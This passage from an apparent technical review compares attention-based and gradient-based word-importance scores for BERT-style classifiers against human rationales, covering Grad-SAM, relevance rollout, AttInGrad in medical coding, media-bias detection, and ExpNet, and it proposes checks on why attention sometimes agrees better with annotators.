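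Setting negative gradients to zero raises F1 from 0.743 to 0.949 on IMDb. Multiplying by the attention weight adds much less, since the positive gradients alone score within 0.016 of Grad-SAM in every column. Most of the useful information in Grad-SAM therefore seems to come from the gradient.

Barkan and colleagues claim that Grad-SAM beats all the alternatives, but on AG News, masking the words with the most [CLS] attention lowers accuracy more (0.177 against 0.140 for Grad-SAM). The F1 comparison may also be uneven. Grad-SAM reuses the original classifier, while the figures for [CLS] attention and the input gradient are within 0.01 of those that Jain and colleagues reported for FRESH, which trains a second classifier on the extracts. On AG News, Grad-SAM also has an advantage because it takes the gradient for the correct label, so it can keep words that support that label even when the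 model misclassified the full text. Barkan and colleagues did not compare any of these scores with human rationales.

### Carrying relevance through the layers

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiply the gradient by a relevance score instead of the attention weight. To compute relevance, they assign 1 to the chosen label and pass that value back through the network. At each step, each input gets a share in proportion to its contribution to the step's output.

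Skip connections can produce very large proportional shares, which make the calculation unstable. For example, if a skip connection adds 1,000 and −999 to get 1, the shares are 1,000 and −999, which add up to 1. The paper rescales the shares by their absolute size, which gives each input about 0.5 here and keeps the total at 1.

With $R^{(\ell)}$ for the relevance that reaches the attention weights of layer $\ell$, and the mean taken over heads, the method computes

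$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h \max\!\big(0, \nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The row of $C$ for [CLS] holds the word scores. This is attention rollout with a different quantity in place of the attention weights, and its scores depend on which label one wants to explain.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf fine-tuned BERT on ERASER's film reviews and compared the 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens with the human rationales. Their method had a higher token F1 than raw last-layer attention and rollout at every length. The paper presents the results only as curves, on an axis that runs to about 0.25. The shortest extracts cannot score high. If a human rationale has 73 tokens, the average in ERASER's training reviews, ten correct tokens give an F1 of only 0.24.

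The comparison did not include an input-gradient score such as gradient × input. Only the image experiments tested the method's parts separately. In those experiments, replacing the gradient with the attention weight lowered the overlap with the outlined objects from 62.0% to 59.9%.

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, reports token F1 scores for GAE, a later method by the same three researchers that also combines attention gradients with relevance. On film-review sentences, GAE scored 0.350, raw attention 0.327 and rollout 0.133. On hate speech, they scored 0.391, 0.362 and 0.356 respectively. GAE's lead over raw attention is within the margin of error on film reviews but not on hate speech.

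### AttInGrad and medical coding

Hospitals attach standard codes to a patient's record for statistics and billing. Edin, Maistro and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, trained a model to predict the codes from discharge summaries, and compared its word scores with the passages that annotators had marked as evidence for each code. Their combined score, AttInGrad, multiplies attention by the length of the gradient × input vector:

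$$\mathrm{score}_j = \alpha_j \, \lVert x_j \odot \nabla_{x_j} f \rVert_2 .$$

The gradient here is with respect to the input embedding, not the attention weight. The table gives the standard model's averages over ten training runs, with F1 and AUPRC as percentages.

| Score | F1 ± standard deviation | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 31.4 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
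| Gradient × input (length) | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 24.8 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Attention × its own gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 29.0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 37.1 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.47 |

AttInGrad's rationales match the annotators' more closely than those from attention or gradient × input alone. AttInGrad also has the highest comprehensiveness, but gradient × input has better (lower) sufficiency.

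Attention often went to tokens without letters or digits, such as punctuation and line breaks. These make up 32.2% of the tokens in the test documents but 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Some training runs put much more attention on them than others, and agreement with the annotators was lower in those runs. Edin and colleagues suspect that the model stores information about nearby words at these positions. Nothing in training determines which position it uses, so the position can change from run to run.

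Multiplying attention weights by gradient × input scores can correct for high attention on punctuation, but only if the relevant word receives enough attention. For example, if a full stop has an attention weight of 0.5 and a gradient × input score of 0.05, while "endocarditis" has 0.1 and 0.6, the products are 0.025 and 0.06, so "endocarditis" ranks first. If its attention weight were only 0.02, its product would be 0.012 and the full stop would rank first.

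This may also explain why attention × its own gradient agrees with the annotators less than plain attention does, for all five training methods Edin and colleagues tried. If the full stop's final vector carries information about the disease, the output depends on that vector, so the derivative with respect to its attention weight is large. Tracing the information back to the word it came from requires a gradient at the input embeddings.

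A simpler correction achieves much of the same improvement. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of all tokens without letters or digits to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, which reduced AttInGrad's lead from 5.0 points to 2.2.

It is less clear why gradient × input did poorly. It varied little between runs and did not favour punctuation, yet only rollout overlapped less with the marked evidence. Edin and colleagues say only that attention and gradients rarely made the same mistakes. Combining them helped most when the model failed to predict a code that belonged to the record, where F1 was 27.7 for attention, 27.2 for gradient × input and 35.7 for AttInGrad.

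Training attention on the marked evidence raised its F1 to 42.2 but left the F1 of gradient × input almost unchanged at 32.0. Without that training, AttInGrad reached 41.9 on a model trained to ignore unimportant words. It still needed some marked evidence, because Edin and colleagues used marked validation texts to choose the cut-off for F1. AttInGrad also leads on AUPRC, which doesn't depend on that cut-off.

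The attention weights in this study come from an added layer with a separate set of weights for each code. This layer has one head and no skip connection, so it is more like the added layer in ERASER's models than like BERT's own [CLS] attention. Edin and colleagues warn that the results may differ for models with several heads and skip connections in the last layer.

### Biased words in news sentences

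Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, tested BERT's own [CLS] attention on sentences from 14 American news outlets. Five trained annotators had labelled each sentence as biased or unbiased and highlighted the words responsible for the bias, on average fewer than two per biased sentence. Their agreement on the biased-or-unbiased labels was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

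The study fine-tuned two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, with and without regularising last-layer [CLS] attention towards the highlighted words. It compared that attention with rollout and with attention × gradient, keeping the sign. The table gives AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Regularised | [CLS] attention | Rollout | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
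| BERT-base | No | 0.523 | 0.497 | 0.583 |
| BERT-base | Yes | 0.476 | 0.506 | 0.566 |
| BERT-large | No | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.621 |
| BERT-large | Yes | 0.487 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
| RoBERTa-base | No | 0.492 | 0.426 | 0.687 |
| RoBERTa-base | Yes | 0.575 | 0.465 | 0.674 |
| RoBERTa-large | No | 0.470 | 0.484 | 0.620 |
| RoBERTa-large | Yes | 0.512 | 0.522 | 0.661 |

Attention × gradient has the highest average in all eight rows of the paper's table, and its lead is larger on RoBERTa (0.10 to 0.20) than on BERT (0.04 to 0.07). The paper says, however, that no method consistently dominates and that attention × gradient generally does well on BERT.

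Individual results vary widely, with standard deviations of around 0.3 for attention × gradient. If these describe differences between sentences, the roughly 200 biased sentences in the test set would give each average a standard error of about 0.02. The RoBERTa leads would then probably not be due to chance, but the smallest BERT lead might be. Even the best average, 0.687, means a highlighted word outscores an unhighlighted one only about two times in three.

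Regularisation, which targets the [CLS] attention weights, raised their agreement with the annotators for RoBERTa but lowered it for BERT. For BERT-base, it also raised the attention × gradient score from 0.623 to 0.658 on the validation data but lowered it from 0.583 to 0.566 on the test data.

Chen and colleagues also examined faithfulness, but for attention heads rather than word scores. They masked the highlighted words, restored the original outputs of the most influential heads, and measured how much of the gap in predicted probability between biased and unbiased sentences this recovered. Without regularisation, restoring thirty heads recovered 57% of the gap in BERT-base and 7% in RoBERTa-large. The share recovered was not consistently related to agreement with the annotators.

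Some of the percentages mean little because Chen and colleagues replaced each model's classification layer with a separate linear classifier for this test. The original BERT-large model without regularisation had a macro F1 of 0.81, but the gap in this test was only 0.016 to begin with, so restoring 92% of it is not strong evidence. The test also doesn't show whether the highest-scoring words drove the predictions.

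### A scorer trained on human rationales

Mihaila replaces the fixed formula with a small neural network, ExpNet, that learns to turn attention weights into word scores. For each token, ExpNet receives 24 numbers from BERT's last layer, which are the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads. It uses a hidden layer of 16 units to produce the probability that a person would mark the token. BERT doesn't change, and ExpNet uses no gradients.

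Mihaila used three tasks, sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability (CoLA), training ExpNet on rationales from two and testing it on the third. People marked the rationales in all the test sentences, but a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, marked those in the training sentences for sentiment and grammar. ExpNet had a token F1 of 0.398 on sentiment, 0.473 on hate speech and 0.468 on grammar, compared with 0.350, 0.396 and 0.356 for the best of thirteen other methods.

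These figures are not comparable with those of attention or gradients, because ExpNet is trained on rationales that people marked. Testing it on a new task prevents it from memorising that task's vocabulary, but it can still learn annotators' general habits, which the other methods cannot.

ExpNet also determines how many words to return, while the other methods always return a fixed number. On sentiment, its precision of 0.285 and recall of 0.660 imply that it marks about 2.3 times as many words as people do. Raw attention marks about 0.8 times as many as people do. On grammar, the fixed number is 15, which is more than many of the sentences contain. Raw attention has a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.214 there, so it must have selected practically every word. Any ranking would get the same F1 of 0.353 under that rule. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, and by that measure ExpNet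 leads only on sentiment.

ExpNet also provides little evidence about faithfulness, because it learns only to predict what people would mark. But its results suggest that averaging the heads discards useful information. A version that used only the 12 weights from [CLS] still scored 0.397 on sentiment and 0.484 on hate speech. Treviso and colleagues similarly found that their best single head beat the average of the heads in its layer.

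### Choosing between attention and gradients

These studies weaken the case for using attention alone. On BERT-style classifiers, attention × gradient beat [CLS] attention in every row of the media-bias study's results and in all the masking tests by Eggen and colleagues. Medical coding is the exception, but AttInGrad still did better than attention there.

The studies don't show that gradients alone would be better. In medical coding, multiplying gradient × input by attention raised F1 from 31.6 to 41.5, so the attention weights contained information about the annotators' choices that the gradient score lacked. The media-bias study didn't test a gradient score alone. None of the studies used BERT's own [CLS] attention to compare attention × gradient with the length of gradient × input on human rationales.

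A developer who can run a backward pass can use both attention and gradients, because the same pass gives the gradients for the input embeddings and for the attention weights. A developer who has only the attention weights can still leave punctuation and special tokens out of the ranking. In medical coding, this recovered most of AttInGrad's improvement over attention.

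## Why attention sometimes agrees better with people

Attention agreed with people much better than gradients did on the copy editors' corrections and in the translation shared task, but elsewhere it did only slightly better or no better. Several explanations fit this pattern, and more than one may be true. Researchers have partly tested some of them, and the published figures allow a few more checks.

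### A weak gradient baseline

Stevens and Su compared attention with only one gradient formula, so a different formula might have done as well as attention. One way to improve gradient × input is to drop its sign, and the table gives the share of attention's lead over the signed score that disappears with this change.

| Model | Spelling errors | Deletions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 70% | 36% |
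| SciBERT | 74% | 35% |

The unreliable sign therefore accounts for most of the gap on spelling errors, but only about a third of it on deletions.

The zero-point problem may explain why the sign is so unreliable. Because of LayerNorm, gradient × input is practically zero for the sum of a token's word, position and segment embeddings, so the word's share must cancel the rest:

$$\nabla f \cdot (e_{\text{word}} + e_{\text{pos}} + e_{\text{seg}}) \approx 0, \qquad \nabla f \cdot e_{\text{word}} \approx -\nabla f \cdot (e_{\text{pos}} + e_{\text{seg}}).$$

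A word's score is therefore roughly the negative of the score for its position and segment, which contain no information about spelling. Whether "descripted" gets a positive score depends on how the gradient happens to line up with the embedding for, say, position 3. Stevens and Su did not test this inference from BERT's architecture, but it is consistent with an estimate from their published figures that the sign was wrong in nearly half of the sentences where BERT's largest unsigned score fell on the misspelling. Taking the magnitude removes the sign but does not move the zero point, so the unsigned score may still be a weak baseline.

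A test with planted evidence supports this suspicion. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted artificial tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that determined the labels of film reviews and Wikipedia comments. Depending on the shortcut, one token set the label by itself, one token set it only if a second was present, or the order of two tokens set it. BERT classified at least 99.7% of the planted test texts correctly, while a BERT trained only on the original texts got 50%, so the planted tokens must have driven the predictions. The table gives the range of precision, the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted, over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

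| Score on BERT | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| LIME (3,000 altered texts) | 0.59 | 1.00 |

Gradient × input, the score that Stevens and Su chose, does badly here, while the gradient norm is almost perfect. On an LSTM, by contrast, gradient × input had a precision of 1.00 when one planted token was enough to determine the label, but 0.35 to 0.92 when the label depended on two. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, which would help the norm but wouldn't explain why gradient × input fails on BERT. The precision of integrated gradients also depends on the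 baseline. Changing the baseline from zero to [MASK] raised precision in seven of the nine combinations and left it unchanged in two, while changing it to [PAD], the token that fills up short texts, lowered precision in six.

These results come from one training run per setting, and they measure faithfulness rather than agreement with people. They suggest the gradient baseline was probably weak, but they don't show that the gradient norm would match the copy editors. In medical coding, attention agreed with annotators better than even the length of the gradient × input vector did, so a poor gradient formula probably isn't the whole explanation. The missing control is to compute the gradient norm on Stevens and Su's sentences, using their trained models.

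### Context in the late layers

Stevens and Su propose instead that attention weights can represent a word's relevance in context. Last-layer [CLS] attention applies to vectors that 11 earlier layers have already mixed, so the vector at "note" may already encode that the phrase around it is superfluous. DeYoung and colleagues blame the same mixing for attention's lack of faithfulness. Both views can be right, because a large weight can fall on the word an editor deleted without showing which words the model used to judge it.

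Gradients at the input embeddings don't ignore context, since they pass through the whole network and depend on every other word. The difference lies in how the two kinds of score divide the credit when words matter only in combination. Suppose a source word has the value $a$ and its translation the value $b$, each either 1 or −1, and the output detects a mismatch:

$$f = \frac{1 - ab}{2}.$$

When the two values differ, $f$ is 1 and gradient × input gives each word 0.5. If an early layer computes the mismatch and stores it at the position of the translated word, gradient × hidden vector above that layer gives the translated word 1 and the source word 0. Another translated word with a score of 0.7 would then outrank the error at the input but not at the deeper layer.

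If this explanation is right, attention's lead should be larger where words can't be judged alone. Its lead over unsigned gradient × input is larger on deletions than on spelling errors. But its lead over the signed score is smaller on deletions, both for BERT (0.37 against 0.43) and for RoBERTa. Signed scores on deletions are so low that they have little room to fall, which makes these differences hard to interpret.

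If the context explanation is right, gradients should also improve when computed at deeper layers. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras designed their translation experiment around this idea, and integrated gradients at layer 10 nearly matched attention. They also ran LIME, which removes words from the input text. For the model trained on people's ratings, LIME's AUC was between 0.51 and 0.55, close to chance, while integrated gradients at the hidden layer reached 0.64 to 0.73. LIME had done well in ERASER, where single words are often enough to support a label. The contrast fits the context explanation, but LIME differs from integrated gradients in more than depth. For the model trained to predict the amount of editing, the gap between the two methods on Estonian was only 0.02.

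In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped random words in half of a set of human translations, then trained a model to detect the damaged translations (F1 of 0.97). They measured each word's importance by adding as much noise to the hidden vectors as the prediction could tolerate. The error signal developed with depth, and in the later layers the damaged words received higher importance scores than the others.

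Depth doesn't always help, though. Even at its best layer, the gradient × hidden vector score that Treviso and colleagues tested did much worse than attention. Attention also fails on some judgements that seem to depend on context, such as whether a word makes a news sentence biased. Chen and colleagues found that ordinary [CLS] attention was close to chance at finding such words, although all their classifiers had a macro F1 above 0.80. They conclude that the quality of the word scores depends on the particular model's attention structure as well as on the method.

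Stevens and Su measured attention at every layer but gradients only at the input. A direct test would compute the same gradient score at each layer of their BERT, using the edited sentences, and compare it with attention at that layer. If context is the reason attention agrees better with people, the gap should narrow with depth, and narrow more for deletions than for spelling errors.

### Words in several pieces

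Stevens and Su add up the scores of a word's pieces, which favours misspellings that the tokenizer splits. This effect should be stronger for attention because signed gradient scores can cancel. Three equal attention weights add up to three times the size of one, while three gradient scores of equal size and random signs typically add up to about 1.7 times the size of one.

The advantage could be very large. For example, the table gives the misspelling's expected reciprocal rank in a 20-word sentence when the tokenizer splits the misspelling into three pieces, leaves the other words whole, and every token gets a random score between 0 and 1.

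| Treatment of the misspelling | Expected reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Sum of three pieces | 0.89 |
| Largest of three pieces | 0.33 |
| Average of three pieces | 0.12 |
| Word left whole | 0.18 |

Summing random scores would thus beat the 0.841 that BERT's attention achieved. Real attention weights are much less even than these scores. If one piece holds nearly all of a word's weight, the sum is close to the maximum, and the advantage shrinks towards the second row. How much summing helped Stevens and Su therefore depends on how the weights were distributed and how often the misspellings were split, neither of which they report.

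Two of their results suggest that splitting isn't the main cause. SciBERT's attention ranked the misspelled word first far less often when SciBERT missed the error than when it caught it, even though the scores were sums in both cases. Attention's lead over unsigned gradient × input is also larger on deletions, where the tokenizer splits few words.

Translation studies offer some evidence in the other direction. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras used the largest score among a word's pieces and found attention and integrated gradients nearly tied. Treviso and colleagues summed the pieces' scores, as the later, related *CometKiwi* (2022) does, and found attention far ahead. Rare words are split more often and are presumably harder to translate, so summing could have raised attention's agreement with the error marks. But the two studies also differ in their models, gradient formulas and choice of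 heads, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Other rules for combining the scores of a word's pieces would also bias the comparison. Mihaila uses the maximum and describes the evaluation as unaffected by splitting, but a word with three pieces has three chances of getting a high score, as the table shows. *More Than Words* (2021) averages the pieces, so "ailments", which its tokenizer splits into three, gets the mean of three scores. If scores are random, averaging makes a split word less likely to rank first than a whole one.

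Comparing misspellings with correctly spelled words that have the same number of pieces would settle the matter. If attention ranks "ailments" as high as a three-piece misspelling, the high rank comes from the splitting and not the error. Testing misspellings that the tokenizer leaves whole and repeating the analysis with sums, maxima and averages would also help. Stevens and Su released their data and code, and none of these checks requires training a new model.

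### What people mark and what the model uses

A faithful score agrees less with people when the model relies on words that annotators wouldn't mark. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT sentiment classifiers largely ignored the text of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". An annotator might highlight "beautifully acted", while a faithful score would pick out the rating. Gradients could therefore agree less with people than attention does because gradients are more faithful.

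BERT's results on spelling errors are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. Its attention had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.895 when BERT caught the error and 0.717 when it missed it, and the score for unsigned gradient × input dropped as well. Attention may have agreed less with the editors because BERT relied on other words when it missed the error. But obvious misspellings may also be easier both to classify and to locate, which would produce the same drop.

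Comparing attention's lead over the gradient across the groups is more informative. If gradients agree less with people because the model used different words than people did, that lead should be larger when the classifier is wrong, assuming that this is when it most often relied on the wrong words. The table gives attention's lead over unsigned gradient × input in mean reciprocal rank.

| Edits | Model | Model right | Model wrong |
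|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | BERT | 0.165 | 0.082 |
| Spelling errors | RoBERTa | 0.179 | 0.116 |
| Spelling errors | SciBERT | 0.132 | −0.133 |
| Deletions | BERT | 0.326 | 0.153 |
| Deletions | RoBERTa | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| Deletions | SciBERT | 0.249 | 0.078 |

Attention's lead is smaller in every row when the model is wrong, which is the opposite of the prediction. The edited sentences therefore don't support the idea that gradients agreed less with people because they were more faithful to the model. They don't refute it either, because a model can reach the right label through an irrelevant word, or the wrong label after giving the right word too little importance.

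To rule out the effect of easy sentences, one could train the same model several times and compare agreement with people on sentences that some runs classify correctly and others don't. The sentence and its correction stay the same, so any difference between runs must come from the models.

The planted tokens offer an even sharper test. A person marking sentiment would never highlight "#0", yet it determines BERT's prediction in those texts. If [CLS] attention falls on the sentiment words instead, it agrees with people by being less faithful to the model. If it falls on "#0", attention is more faithful than its critics suppose, at least for simple cues. Bastings and colleagues tested only the most popular saliency methods, not attention, but they released their models and data, so others could run this test.

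### Measures and settings

Some of attention's advantages may come from the way researchers set up the comparison. Its two largest leads in ERASER, for instance, could come from tied weights. The result can also depend on the measure. Attention has a higher AUC than integrated gradients for Romanian translations (0.79 against 0.75) and Nepali ones (0.69 against 0.66), and the two are nearly tied for Estonian. Yet integrated gradients puts an error in first place more often in all three languages, because a score can order the whole sentence well and still miss the top position. The choice of measure can't explain the copy editors' results, though, because BERT's attention also puts the misspelled word first much more often there than unsigned gradient × input does.

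Rationale length and the averaging method can each change the outcome of a close comparison, though neither favours attention in principle. *More Than Words* limits highlights to 10% of the text and cuts off sentences that exceed this, so that methods that select sentences don't gain from marking more words than methods that select single words. Mihaila counts correct and incorrect words over the whole dataset before calculating F1, which gives texts with long rationales more influence than averaging F1 across texts would.

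Special tokens could also help attention by filtering out idle heads. Stevens and Su suspect that SciBERT detects the need for an edit in its earlier layers, and that its later heads attend to [SEP] because the work is already done. Suppose one such head gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to the words, while an active head does the reverse. Summing the heads then gives the active head nine times as much weight in the ranking of the words. This explanation is an inference, but it is easy to check by rescaling each head's weights on the words to add up to one before combining the heads. If agreement with people falls, the filtering was part of attention's advantage. The filtering would make little difference if every head in the last layer is nearly idle, as may be the case in SciBERT.

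Gradients, unlike attention, also require choosing which output to explain. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) contrasts the score of the predicted label with the loss for the correct one. These concern different labels only when the model is wrong. Stevens and Su's classifier has a single output, so switching the label only reverses the sign of every gradient. Because the unsigned scores stay the same, the choice of label can't explain why attention agrees better with people than those scores do.

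For the signed scores, it should matter a great deal which label is explained. Stevens and Su's formula takes the gradient for the predicted label, so a misspelling that pushes BERT towards "needs editing" should rank near the top when BERT catches the error and near the bottom when it misses it. But the mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 for caught errors and 0.422 for missed ones. These figures are too close for the sign to have worked as intended, so explaining the correct label instead would probably not have fixed the signed score.

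Researchers can also take the gradient of the probability instead of the raw score. Stevens and Su, like Bastings and colleagues, compute the probability from a single score with a sigmoid function, so the choice doesn't affect how gradient norm or gradient × input rank tokens. It can change integrated gradients, because the sigmoid multiplies each gradient by $p(1-p)$. This factor varies along the path from the baseline and gives more weight to steps where the probability is near 0.5. In Bastings and colleagues' test on toxic comments with a single planted token and a [MASK] baseline, precision was 0.69 with the raw score and 0.27 to 0.28 with the probability. A comparison between attention and integrated gradients can therefore depend on this choice, which papers don't always report.
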